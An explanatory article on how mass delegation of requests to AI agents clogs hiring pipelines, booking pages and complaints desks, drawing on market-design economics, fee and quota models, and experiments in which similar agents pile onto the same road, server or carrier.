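# Congestion when millions of people delegate tasks to AI agents: how shared channels clog and how to restore them

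## What congestion caused by delegated AI agents is

Congestion caused by delegated AI agents occurs when hiring pipelines, booking pages, complaints lines or inboxes clog because software lets people send requests with almost no effort, while handling each request still takes time. For example, a job seeker might start an agent before bed and wake to find 200 applications sent. Software could already come close to that in October 2024, when a reporter started a bot on LinkedIn and left it running on a laptop in a restaurant. It filled in forms, generated résumés and wrote cover letters. 404 Media's *‘I Applied to 2,843 Roles’* reports that it applied to 17 jobs in an hour. At that rate, 200 applications take just under twelve hours.

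In an interview with Royle (2026, *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*), Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, described $20 tools that apply to every opening on its platform. He also described recruiters who get hundreds or thousands of applications in a day or two and cannot keep up.

An AI agent here means software built on a language model that carries out a task for a person, from drafting a letter to completing a booking. Some economists use the term more narrowly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), for example, uses it for systems that take a general instruction, then form and execute a complex plan on their own. The wider sense is more useful for explaining congestion, because drafting alone removes much of the work that used to limit how many requests people sent.

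A shared channel is a route that many people use to reach a limited resource. Its capacity is the number of requests the receiver can properly consider, or the number of slots the receiver can give out, in a given time. A recruiter who gets through 3,000 résumés in an afternoon by looking only at the names of universities has not properly considered them. The response rate is the share of requests that somebody reads or serves. The congestion externality is the burden that one person's request places on other users and on the receiver, and that the sender does not bear.

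The job seeker with the 200 applications is behaving sensibly. Writing the two-hundredth by hand might take half an hour, which only a job the person really wanted would justify. With an agent it takes almost none of the person's time, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an interview is reason enough to apply. The job seeker doesn't consider the employer's time or the slightly worse odds for every other applicant. Other applicants reason the same way, so the response rate falls and each application is worth less, which gives everyone a reason to send more. Employers meanwhile bring in AI to filter the applications. Chait calls this the "AI doom loop". Holding back doesn't help an individual applicant, since five careful applications land in the same pile as everyone else's. The harm done by one more request depends largely on how full the channel already was.

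### What one request does to the others

A request can use up the receiver's attention, displace someone else's request, or make all requests less informative. The Markup, a small news organisation, faced all three problems within a day when it advertised for an engineer. Its article *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) reports that it received more than 400 applications in 12 hours. One person, the product director Andrew Losowsky, had to read them all.

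The Markup took the advertisement off three large job boards in less than a day and looked for applicants through its own outreach. The early flood of applications therefore shut out engineers who would have found the listing on the second day.

The form asked applicants why they wanted to work there, and the suspicious ones replied with the same four sentences, assembled from the organisation's "About" page and the job posting. A good answer used to show that the applicant had done some reading and thinking. Once anyone can produce one in seconds, it shows very little, even when the applicant wrote it sincerely. The loss of information is this decline in what a receiver can learn about a sender from a request. The Markup's case doesn't cleanly measure how honest job seekers use agents, because many of the applications showed signs of fraud, such as phone numbers shared between supposedly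 different people. But the applications took up hours of Losowsky's time regardless of who sent them.

Distinguishing these effects matters because fixing one can leave another unchanged. Hiring more recruiters relieves the shortage of attention, but the letters they read still all look alike. Displacement occurs when, for example, one diner's agent takes a table that another diner wanted. The restaurant still seats one party, and the first diner gains what the second loses. The total benefit falls only if the table goes to somebody who values it less or doesn't turn up, or if everyone spends time and money competing for it.

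### Attention, slots and answers

Channels also differ in which resource is scarce. In hiring pipelines and inboxes, it is the receiver's attention. Receivers can ignore what they don't have time to read, so when they are overloaded, senders get no reply, and strong applications go unread along with weak ones.

Restaurant tables, medical appointments and concert tickets are slots in fixed supply. A restaurant with forty tables fills forty tables whether fifty people ask or five thousand. Extra requests change who gets a table, and under first come, first served, that tends to be whoever has the most persistent software. Such software is now an ordinary consumer product. ChatGPT can find open tables, book them and join waitlists on the review site Yelp (Komando, 2026, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*).

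Complaints desks, benefit offices and courts have to answer each request. They cannot ignore the ones that exceed their capacity, so overload causes delays, including for people who have never used an agent. Demand for delegating such requests looks considerable. Meta advertises that Muse, the personal agent it released in September 2026, can lower a user's bill (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*). In an international survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 34% of respondents said they would prefer an AI assistant to contact customer service and fix a problem without their involvement.

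A remedy that suits one of these channels can be indefensible in another. A recruiter may reasonably ask people to apply less often, but a benefit office that capped claims could deprive someone of money the law grants them. A lottery is a fair way to allocate concert tickets but not to decide lawsuits. Some channels mix the types. A job is also a slot that only one person can fill, but an employer facing 3,000 applications runs short of reading time long before it hires anyone. The resource that runs out first is usually the best guide to which remedies are worth trying.

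### Congestion before AI agents

Economists who design markets used the term "congestion" long before people could delegate a job search to software. In *What have we learned from market design?*, Alvin Roth (2008) described what a marketplace must do to work well. It must be thick, meaning that it brings together enough participants who are ready to deal. It must then overcome the congestion that thickness can bring, by giving people enough time, or making transactions fast enough, to consider enough alternatives and arrive at a satisfactory one. It must also be safe and simple to take part in. Congestion in this sense is a shortage of time relative to the number of possible deals.

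Roth's main example is the market for newly qualified American doctors. Hospitals competed by hiring ever earlier, until by 1945 some were signing up students almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a fixed date, which stopped the early hiring but caused congestion. If a hospital's first choice took time to decide and then declined, the next candidates had often accepted posts elsewhere. So hospitals began to demand immediate answers, sometimes within the same phone call, and students had to decide without knowing what else they might be offered. In the early 1950s the profession set up a central clearinghouse, in which students and hospitals each submit a ranked list and a fixed procedure matches them.

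The clearinghouse fixed the congestion in offers, but congestion has since developed earlier in the process, in applications and interviews. Roth, in *Market design and maintenance*, observes that electronic systems make it easy to apply to many hospital programmes but no quicker or cheaper to evaluate an application fully. As others apply more widely, each applicant's chances per application fall, so each sends more, and the programmes in turn want to interview more people. Roth's account of this spiral requires only a form that applicants can copy, not AI, which suggests that agents are speeding up an old market problem and that some of the old remedies may still work. In 2025, Roth said that sending applications in the wider job market was getting easier faster than processing them was, and that "We're deep into congestion" (reprinted on Roth's blog in *Congestion and signaling in the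 job market*, 2025).

### Lower transaction costs, fuller channels

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and three colleagues, starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using a market shape how an economy organises itself. These costs include finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Most of this work is human labour, and agents could do it at very low cost. People will delegate a task when the agent decides better than they would, or when it decides about as well, or even somewhat worse, but saves them a lot of effort.

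Delegating tasks to AI agents could bring large gains. An agent can compare every phone contract against its user's habits, and it can keep many negotiations going at once because running it costs almost nothing. But when an agent collects twenty quotes to make one purchase, nineteen sellers answer a request without making a sale.

Shahidi and colleagues give job applications as an example. Customised cover letters that are easy to produce may flood employers, raise screening costs and make it harder to pick the right candidate. They add that it can be rational for each person to have an agent apply, post or send messages en masse, even though these acts were valuable partly for what they signalled about the person behind them. Agents therefore both lower transaction costs and cause congestion. They expect platforms to respond with charges, limits and identity checks.

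Agents could also relieve congestion. Clearinghouses like the one that matches new doctors with hospitals are rare, partly because few people have the patience to rank hundreds of options. An agent that had learned its user's preferences could do the ranking, and a market could then match everyone at once instead of leaving them to flood one another with requests.

This account rests on economic theory, with few measurements of agents at work, and Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. Hadfield and Koh also leave open whether agents searching on people's behalf will generate "equilibrium congestion", meaning congestion that persists once everyone has adjusted to everyone else, and whether it could cancel the gains from easier search.

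### Requests that effort used to deter

There are good reasons not to treat the new volume as a nuisance. The effort of making a request was always a crude filter, because it deterred people with two jobs, poor English or a disability that makes forms an ordeal, as well as people with frivolous requests. Shahidi and colleagues think that the things people would never have attempted without an agent may matter more than the tasks it takes over from them. For example, a customer might let a wrong charge stand because the phone queue lasts an hour. If an agent then writes the complaint, the company may call it congestion, even though the customer was entitled to complain and the company had been keeping money it owed them.

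Paddy Lambros, whose company Dex sells an AI career agent, told Fortune (2025) that job seekers adopted these tools so quickly because recruitment had served them badly for years. Lambros has a product to sell, but the complaint is believable from anyone who has sent fifty careful applications and heard nothing. Shahidi and colleagues also cite research in which algorithmic help with writing applications raised applicants' chances of being hired. That help could have reduced other applicants' chances if they were competing for the same jobs.

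A rise in requests does not by itself measure harm. For job applications and sales messages, one fair test is whether the sender would still have sent the request if charged what it costs the receiver to handle. This test fails for benefits and complaints, because a charge can deter a poor claimant who is owed money. For those, the test is whether the claim is valid. If a benefit office's valid claims double, the office is short of staff, and its queue used to be shorter because people went without money they were owed. Each valid claim still lengthens the wait for everyone behind it, and somebody has to pay for the extra capacity.

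### How far delegation goes today

Most people still have AI do the drafting and submit the result themselves. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults found that 49% use AI chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Far fewer let AI act alone. In EY's survey, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months, and 10% reported using agents to buy products. HRO Today reports that among job seekers who answered a survey by the business-reviews company Clutch, 84% used AI to edit résumés and 66% to write cover letters. Evidence on automatic submission is limited. A software vendor's press release, *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026), puts the share at 20% of AI users in a sample of 500, or about 36 people.

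Tools that complete the whole task are recent. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, dates the commercial arrival of agents that operate a web browser to October 2025, when Perplexity opened its Comet browser to the public. Versions of Claude and Gemini for Chrome followed. According to the study, usage quotas and subscription prices limit how much these agents can do, which protects some channels for now.

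Muse goes further because it runs on its own virtual computer and keeps working after its user puts the phone away. It can send emails, book travel and sell a car, but *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) also reports failures in internal tests. An employee who asked it to watch for fast-selling tickets found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, a failure that ticket sellers should not count on lasting.

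Much of the heaviest use of agents is still technical. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that developers had published for agents and found that 67% served software development and IT. But use is spreading to other work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on usage data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a rapid but uneven shift and finds people using Codex to draft documents and coordinate communication. Anthropic (2026) found that when people used its model Claude to produce a blog post or article, the median chat conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, contained a single human prompt.

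A minority of users can send most of the traffic in a channel. The vendor's figures imply that about seven in every hundred job seekers let software submit applications for them. If those seven send 200 applications each and the other 93 send ten each, the seven send 1,400 of the 2,330 applications, or 60%.

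## Calculating what one more request costs everyone else

A simple model can quantify the harm. Suppose a channel's staff can read K requests a day and R arrive. Each request costs its sender c dollars in time and money, and it costs the receiver h dollars to handle even if nobody opens it. A sender whose request is read gains an average of v dollars, including cases where the answer is no. When R exceeds K, the staff pick K requests at random, so each has a K/R chance of being read.

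One more request is therefore worth Kv/R to the person sending it. People keep sending requests as long as that is more than c, and stop when Kv/R = c. At that point, R = Kv/c and the response rate K/R is c/v. Fishing grounds that anyone can use fill up in the same way, with boats arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of the trip. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, derived a similar condition for junk mail and telemarketing, where the shared resource is the consumer's attention.

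In an invented example, a channel's staff can read K = 100 requests a day, each request they read is worth v = $20 to its sender, and each request that arrives costs the receiver h = $0.10 to handle. When sending a request takes $2 worth of effort, 1,000 arrive each day and the staff read one in ten. If agents cut the cost of sending to two cents, 100,000 arrive and the staff read one in a thousand. In both cases, the 100 senders whose requests are read gain a total of $2,000, and all senders together spend $2,000 on sending. Senders as a group therefore gain nothing from the cheaper technology, while the receiver's daily handling costs rise from $100 to $10,000.

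*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a similar result with the roles reversed, from a field experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not increase. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and job seekers wasted time on those posts. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated marketplace where response rates fell from 48% to 2% once every customer had an agent.

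### The harm from a single request

Once the channel is full, the staff can read an additional request only by leaving someone else's unread. The sender's expected gain therefore comes at the other senders' expense, and the receiver also pays h. The 101st request of the day costs the other senders $19.80 in expected gains, the 1,000th costs them $2, and the 100,000th costs them $0.02.

One more application from a job seeker with an agent therefore does little harm. Including handling, it costs everyone else 12 cents, compared with $2.10 when people wrote by hand. But there are now a hundred times as many applications, and most of the waste falls on receivers. When sending cost $2, about 95% of the waste was the senders' own effort, but at two cents, five-sixths of it is the receivers' handling cost.

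A channel's operator can use the formula in reverse. The operator knows K and R and can estimate c, so they can calculate Rc/K, the value that senders seem to place on a reading. The estimate is rough, because people don't calculate this carefully and may take months to adjust to a new tool. But the operator can use it to work out how a change in price or capacity would affect volume.

### Adding capacity

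In this model, hiring more readers for an overloaded channel doesn't improve the response rate. Doubling K to 200 initially makes each request twice as likely to succeed, so people send more, until requests double to 200,000 and the response rate is back to one in a thousand. Senders gain another $2,000 from the additional readings but spend another $2,000 competing for them. The receiver pays an extra $10,000 in handling, plus the new readers' wages, so hiring them is worthwhile only if each of the hundred additional readings is worth more than $100 to the receiver.

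The result depends on a practically unlimited supply of requests that people would send if the odds of success improved. Job applications and sales messages come close to that, but refund claims don't, because a customer who was overcharged once has only one claim to make.

Software that speeds up reading can run into the same problem. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper on journal peer review, models AI that takes over routine checks but also makes papers easier to produce. In the model, review gets faster only if AI adds more capacity than the additional submissions use up. If marginal papers that pass the technical checks create more work than the added capacity can handle, authors wait longer than before.

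### What a fee recovers

A fee of t dollars per request raises the sender's cost from c to c + t, so the number of requests becomes Kv/(c + t). A $1 fee reduces the number of requests from 100,000 to about 1,960, and the staff read one in twenty of those.

Senders pay about $1,960 in fees, but that money is only transferred to whoever collects it. Sending uses up about $39 of resources and handling uses up about $196, which leaves $1,765 of the $2,000 that the readings are worth. The channel could produce at most $1,988, with exactly 100 requests sent and all of them read. A $1 fee therefore achieves 89% of the maximum.

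| Channel | Requests a day | Response rate | Senders' net gain | Handling cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, $2 a request | 1,000 | 10% | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| With agents, $0.02 a request | 100,000 | 0.1% | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Agents, capacity doubled | 200,000 | 0.1% | $0 | $20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Agents, 10-cent fee | 16,667 | 0.6% | $0 | $1,667 | $0 |
| Agents, $1 fee | about 1,960 | 5.1% | $0 | $196 | $1,765 |
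| Agents, $19.98 fee | 100 | 100% | $0 | $10 | $1,988 |
| Agents, limit of 100 requests | 100 | 100% | $1,998 | $10 | $1,988 |

Total surplus in the table includes fee revenue but leaves out the readers' wages and whatever the receiver gains from reading.

Economists call a charge that makes people pay for the harm they do to others a corrective or Pigouvian fee, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Shahidi and colleagues see this logic in "pay-per-crawl", a service from the network company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for crawling their sites. Such a fee has to cover the crowding of other senders as well as the receiver's handling cost, which is 10 cents in the invented channel. A 10-cent fee would compensate the receiver exactly, but it would let in 16,667 requests for 100 readings and leave no surplus. Discussing her experiment with MIT Sloan, Wiles suggested that employers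 might have to pay 10 cents or a dollar. The surplus in the invented channel would differ greatly between those two fees.

A fee of v − c, or $19.98, eliminates congestion by cutting requests to 100. It gains only $223 more than the $1 fee, and it is risky. All senders in the model are alike, so if the operator overestimates v by a few cents, nobody sends anything. A cautious operator would choose a tolerable volume and set the fee to produce it. For 500 requests a day, for example, the fee is $2,000/500 − $0.02, or $3.98.

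A fee doesn't make the senders any better off, because they now pay in dollars what they used to lose through poor odds. The whole surplus goes to the fee collector, unless the collector returns it in amounts that don't depend on how much each sender sends. With an enforceable limit of 100 requests, the total surplus is the same, but the senders keep $1,998 of it.

Delay can also deter requests, as a fee does. Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals charge authors to submit, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. In Fourie's model, the wait for a decision already discourages some submissions, so the fee only has to discourage enough of the rest to match reviewing capacity. If a slow answer cost each sender $5 in the invented channel, the fee needed to clear it would drop to $14.98.

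Fourie also points to a limitation of any single-channel model. Authors rejected by one journal usually send the paper to another. A fee at one journal therefore reduces reviewers' total work only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to ones that ask for fewer reports. An employer who charges for applications might likewise push large numbers of applicants to other employers.

### When some requests are worth more than others

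The claim that senders gain nothing fails when requests differ in value, as real ones do. Suppose there are 50,000 possible requests a day, with values spread evenly from $40 down to nothing. If each costs two cents to send, people send the most valuable 40,000. A reading is then worth $24 on average, and senders together make $1,600 a day after costs, because those with the most valuable requests gain more than two cents per attempt on average.

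The case for a fee gets stronger. A $1 charge makes the people with the least to gain drop out, which leaves about 3,600 requests, and the average reading is worth about $38.50. Total surplus rises from −$2,400 to about $3,400, but the senders' own gain falls to about $145 because they pay about $3,600 in fees. Anderson and de Palma prove more generally that a small charge increases senders' gains and fee revenue combined in a congested channel where the receiver's benefit doesn't rise as the sender's falls. If the messages that drop out are also the ones receivers value least, receivers read more of the rest.

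Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, explains that raising the cost of sending messages can improve the selection of messages because it shifts screening from receivers to senders, who already know what their messages contain.

That fails if the senders with the most to gain are the ones receivers least want to hear from. Anderson and de Palma call this a Gresham's law of junk mail, after the saying that bad money drives out good. If a dubious offer earns its sender more per reading than an honest one, dubious senders keep entering until honest ones can't cover their costs, and in the extreme case people stop opening their mail. A flat fee doesn't help, because it removes the honest senders first.

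A bigger pool can also be useful if the employer reads every application and hires the best applicant. In *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, Horton and Vasserman consider applicants whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the best of A applicants is A/(A + 1). Going from 9 applicants to 10 raises it from 0.900 to 0.909, but going from 99 to 100 raises it only from 0.9900 to 0.9901. The hundredth applicant has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting the job, which is worth about a hundred times what the application adds to the quality of the hire. Nearly all the difference comes at the expense of the other 99 applicants. Extra applications therefore have some value, but people still send too many because each applicant considers the average return and ignores how little the last application adds.

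### When senders differ in wealth

Adding up costs and benefits in dollars hides how fees deter poorer people more. Suppose two people would each give up half an hour to have someone read their request. One earns $40 an hour and the other $10, so the reading is worth $20 to the first and $5 to the second. A fee between those amounts would deter only the second person, but both would be equally willing to send a request that took effort instead of money.

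Now suppose there is a $1 fee per request. If there are enough better-paid senders, they keep sending until the response rate settles at 5.1%, as before. At that rate, a request is worth about 26 cents to a lower-paid sender but costs $1.02 to send. The fee therefore shuts out every lower-paid sender, although they care about the answer just as much. Sharing the revenue equally would compensate them, but they still wouldn't send requests, because each one would cost more than it was worth to them.

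*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reaches a related result for academic papers by comparing a submission fee with a per-author quota, set so that reviewers have the same expected load under both. As authors have more manuscripts to choose from, the fee can price some authors out. Under a quota, submitting one paper uses up a place another could have taken, so an author who knows which of their papers is best will tend to submit that one. The journal doesn't have to judge quality or detect AI use beforehand. The conclusion that volume is too high still holds when people differ in wealth, but the conclusion that a fee selects the right requests doesn't, unless the operator is content to measure need by ability to pay.

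### When agents bring in people who used to stay away

The example so far assumes that everyone could have sent a request by hand, but some people couldn't, or could only do so at a cost of more than $20. When agents reduce that cost to two cents, these newcomers compete for the same 100 readings. The gain then depends on whose requests they displace. If 50 of the readings go to newcomers with claims worth $60, the day's readings are worth $4,000 instead of $2,000, but the response rate would not reflect that gain.

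When the number of requests is fixed, adding capacity can stop a backlog from growing. Suppose 150 people a day have a valid complaint, each complains once, and the staff can deal with 100. The backlog grows by 50 a day. Raising capacity to 150 stops the growth without attracting more complaints, because everyone with a valid complaint already sends one. A fee would shorten the queue only by deterring people with valid complaints.

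When a channel has room to spare, making it cheaper to send requests is good. One more request costs the receiver 10 cents and costs nobody else anything. Anderson and de Palma find that when a receiver is willing to read more messages than arrive, a small subsidy for sending increases total surplus.

### When receivers can sort cheaply

If rejecting a request with software costs a tenth of a cent instead of 10 cents, handling 100,000 requests costs $100 instead of $10,000. That removes most of the loss in the hypothetical channel, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests or make the senders better off.

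A filter that also improves the selection reduces volume less than one might expect. Suppose it discards nine requests in ten and senders can't predict which. The staff choose their 100 from the remaining 10,000, so a request that gets through has a 1% chance of being chosen instead of 0.1%. But only one in ten gets through, so the overall chance is still 0.1%. If a reading is still worth $20, people still send 100,000 requests. Anderson and de Palma model this kind of sorting with a receiver who glances at envelopes, throws some away and keeps a "maybe" pile. Congestion moves to the pile, and there is still a case for a charge.

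Filtering reduces volume when senders can tell beforehand that they will fail. If an employer automatically checks for a nursing licence, few people without one will apply, provided their agents take the check into account. Sorting by the quality of a cover letter works much less well, because an agent can write a good letter for a weak applicant.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study an employer who can observe qualifications and work history but has to infer everything else from reports that applicants can manipulate. Some applicants are better at manipulation than others, and the employer can't tell which. As those differences grow, the hiring rule that is best for everyone comes closer to using only the observable record. Because the reports still have some value, Qian and Yu propose two tracks, one that admits applicants with strong records directly and another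 that lets some of the others qualify through their reports. Agents therefore reduce the value of low-effort sorting when the receiver relies on prose, so it is most useful when the receiver can check facts.

### Applicants who need only one job

The simple model also ignores that an applicant needs only one job, and that an employer can waste time screening people who have already accepted another. *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models both. Employers post openings, and applicants decide how many to apply for, at a cost per application. When an employer's posting period ends, the employer screens applicants one at a time, at a cost for each, to find out whether they are suitable. A suitable applicant gets an offer and accepts it if it is their first. If the applicant has already accepted another job, the employer tries the next person or gives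 up.

If each application has a chance p of producing an offer, an applicant who sends an average of m applications gets a job with probability 1 − e^(−mp). If a job is worth 1 and each application costs c, the expected gain is 1 − e^(−mp) − cm. This gain is highest at m = ln(p/c)/p when p > c. Each additional application is worth less than the one before because the applicant may already have an offer. This gives applicants a reason to stop applying, which senders in the simple model don't have.

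How much applicants gain depends on how many of them there are per opening. When applicants outnumber openings and screening isn't very expensive, applicants face what Arnosti and colleagues call a "tragedy of the commons". With 1.4 applicants per opening, they get at most half of what they would gain if applying and screening cost nothing. With 1.9, they get at most a third. Lowering the cost of each application doesn't help, because people send proportionally more applications. With two applicants per opening and very low application costs, about half the applicants get jobs, and the total cost of applying uses up about 69% of what those jobs are worth to them. As competition grows further, applicants' gain approaches zero, as in the simple model.

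When openings outnumber applicants, easy applications hurt employers instead. Most applicants get an offer, so an employer who finds a suitable candidate often learns that the person has already accepted another job. Employers then screen so many people that the effort cancels the benefit of hiring, and some stop reading applications altogether. If all employers are alike, their expected gain falls to zero. Arnosti and colleagues show that a market with more openings than applicants always reaches this state if applying becomes easy enough, however little effort screening takes. If so, agents will do the most harm to applicants where jobs are scarce and to employers where workers are scarce.

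Limiting the number of applications per person helps in both situations. Where applicants face the tragedy of the commons, a well-chosen limit brings them close to the best outcome they could get, provided applying takes little effort. Where employers have been giving up, some limit makes both sides better off, because the applicants employers screen are more likely to be available. The number of matches falls slightly, but everyone wastes less effort.

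Applicants and employers don't always want the same limit. If employers rarely lose candidates to each other, any limit that reduces applications leaves employers worse off. But in every case that Arnosti and colleagues plotted, a single limit could give each side at least three-quarters of what it would get under its own preferred limit.

For every limit on applications, there is a cost per application that gives employers the same result. Applicants never gain from the higher cost if they don't get the money back, because paying to apply cancels out what they save through less competition. Cutting the wage can also discourage applications and produce the same total benefit as a limit, again at the applicants' expense.

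These results are for a market in which pay isn't negotiated and all applicants look equally promising before screening. When Arnosti and colleagues let skill vary, a uniform limit sometimes restrained only weaker applicants, which helped the stronger ones. In other cases it restrained only stronger applicants, and weaker ones who had stayed away began to apply. They suggest that raising the cost of applying may suit such a market better than a uniform limit, and note that a limit may be impossible to enforce where people can easily open several accounts.

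## Testing a channel with many agents before relying on it

A clinic that wants to let AI agents use its booking page might first have one agent book an appointment. If the agent finds a free slot, fills in the form and gets a confirmation, the clinic knows that an agent can use the page. But this test doesn't show what will happen when 400 patients' agents try to book the same 100 appointments one morning, because a single agent has no competition.

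In a simulated marketplace described by Strange Loop Canon, customers with hidden preferences over six attributes looked for contractors. Matches improved when AI worked out those preferences from free text instead of a standard form, so a small trial would have looked like a success. But once every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and net welfare fell by 88%.

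Dilution alone can't explain the fall in the response rate from 48% to 2% mentioned earlier. If contractors had kept sending the same number of replies, five times the requests would have cut the rate to just under 10%. At 2%, they were sending only about a fifth as many replies as before, assuming the figures compare the same two runs. The flood may have used up effort that contractors would otherwise have put into replying. The fee formula leaves out this effect because it assumes a fixed reading capacity. Adding prices recovered most of the lost welfare, but the essay doesn't give the number of customers or explain how the prices were set, so it offers little help in choosing a fee.

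### Similar agents make similar choices

Agents can also overload a channel without sending more requests overall, if they send them at the same time. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of sending a request on a given day, and the channel can handle 120 requests a day. If they decide independently, about 100 requests arrive each day, and demand exceeds capacity on fewer than one day in fifty. If they all use an agent that makes the same decision for everyone, 1,000 requests arrive on about one day in ten and none on the others. A test with one agent would not reveal the difference, because that agent has a 10% chance of sending a request in both cases.

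Real agents fall between these extremes. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a letter or a city. When the aim was to give a different answer from a partner, copies of the same model matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but still gave the same answer. Pairing different models, giving them different personas or increasing the randomness of their output made matches less common, but people remained better at avoiding matches even when the models' randomness was set to extreme levels.

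Agents also collide because people tend to schedule tasks on the hour. Anthropic shifts the start of scheduled tasks in Claude Code because many sessions would otherwise call its servers at the same moment. An hourly task can start up to 30 minutes late, and a one-off task set for the hour or half hour can start up to 90 seconds early. A clinic that releases appointments at eight can't count on every agent's developer to shift start times, and its patients would have good reason to avoid an agent that started late.

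### Two roads and a warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road, so trips took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all chose the same road. The agents remembered their own recent trips, and in three of the experiment's four versions they all received the same daily message. Each version ran ten times, for 60 rounds each time.

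With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes. Reporting the previous day's travel times cut that to 71 minutes, and naming the less crowded road cut it to 64. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence to the tip warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, mostly explaining that other drivers would switch or cause crowding. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching. The pattern persisted in all ten runs when the researchers extended them to 100 rounds.

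Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may have helped keep the roads balanced. The researchers then put people and agents in the same groups, all with the warning.

| Agents among 20 drivers | Group average | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
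| 0 | 62 min | 62 min | – |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min |

With ten agents, the agents' trips took ten minutes longer than people's, a gap that is not visible in the group average. People learned to take the road that the agents avoided, which helped the group but mostly benefited the people. If the agents' users had borne these delays, they would have been better off choosing a road themselves.

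The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its average under the warning from 92 minutes to 70–75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the avoidance. The human-only and agent-only groups ran at different times and under different incentives, so they can only be compared roughly.

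Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 65 minutes when five received the warning and the rest received travel times. They averaged 71 minutes when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did.

### Accurate news can cause a pile-up

A message can crowd a channel even when it contains no prediction about other users. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine saw an accurate record that A, which had been down, was working again.

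Sending seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of about 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

Telling agents how many others were competing didn't solve the problem in the two models tested. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. When the whole group received the same number, Sol averaged 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number at all. Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A, whatever number it received.

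*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each arranged one shipment a day for 30 days, choosing among 20 carriers. Total capacity was 1.3 times expected demand, yet on the first day between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run, had the same first choice. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all had the same favourite when they faced the same set of carriers. Full carriers and rising prices later spread the demand, but by the end shippers paid about 80% more and their surplus had halved.

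Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the share of first choices going to the top three carriers from 46% to 29%. It also doubled shippers' surplus, mainly because fewer shipments went unserved. Splitting the shippers among the three AI companies' models had no clear effect. Demand from GPT and Gemini agents was much less concentrated when each agent saw its own random selection of ten or fewer carriers.

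The capacity display probably worked because it changed after every booking, so later agents saw different information from earlier ones. In the server experiment, all the agents had to choose at the same time using the same information. A clinic could update its free slots continuously, or suggest different times to different patients.

### When more sophisticated agents help

A pile-up is harmless if the channel has room for it. When only six jobs remained in the server experiment, sending them all to server A did no harm. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examines how the ratio of capacity to population changes the effect of more sophisticated agents.

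In Johnson's experiment, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The simplest agents flipped a coin weighted to match capacity. More sophisticated agents used language models to predict demand, and Johnson added learning, a mixture of models and the ability to form groups. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it least. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, agents that combined different models with learning almost never overloaded it.

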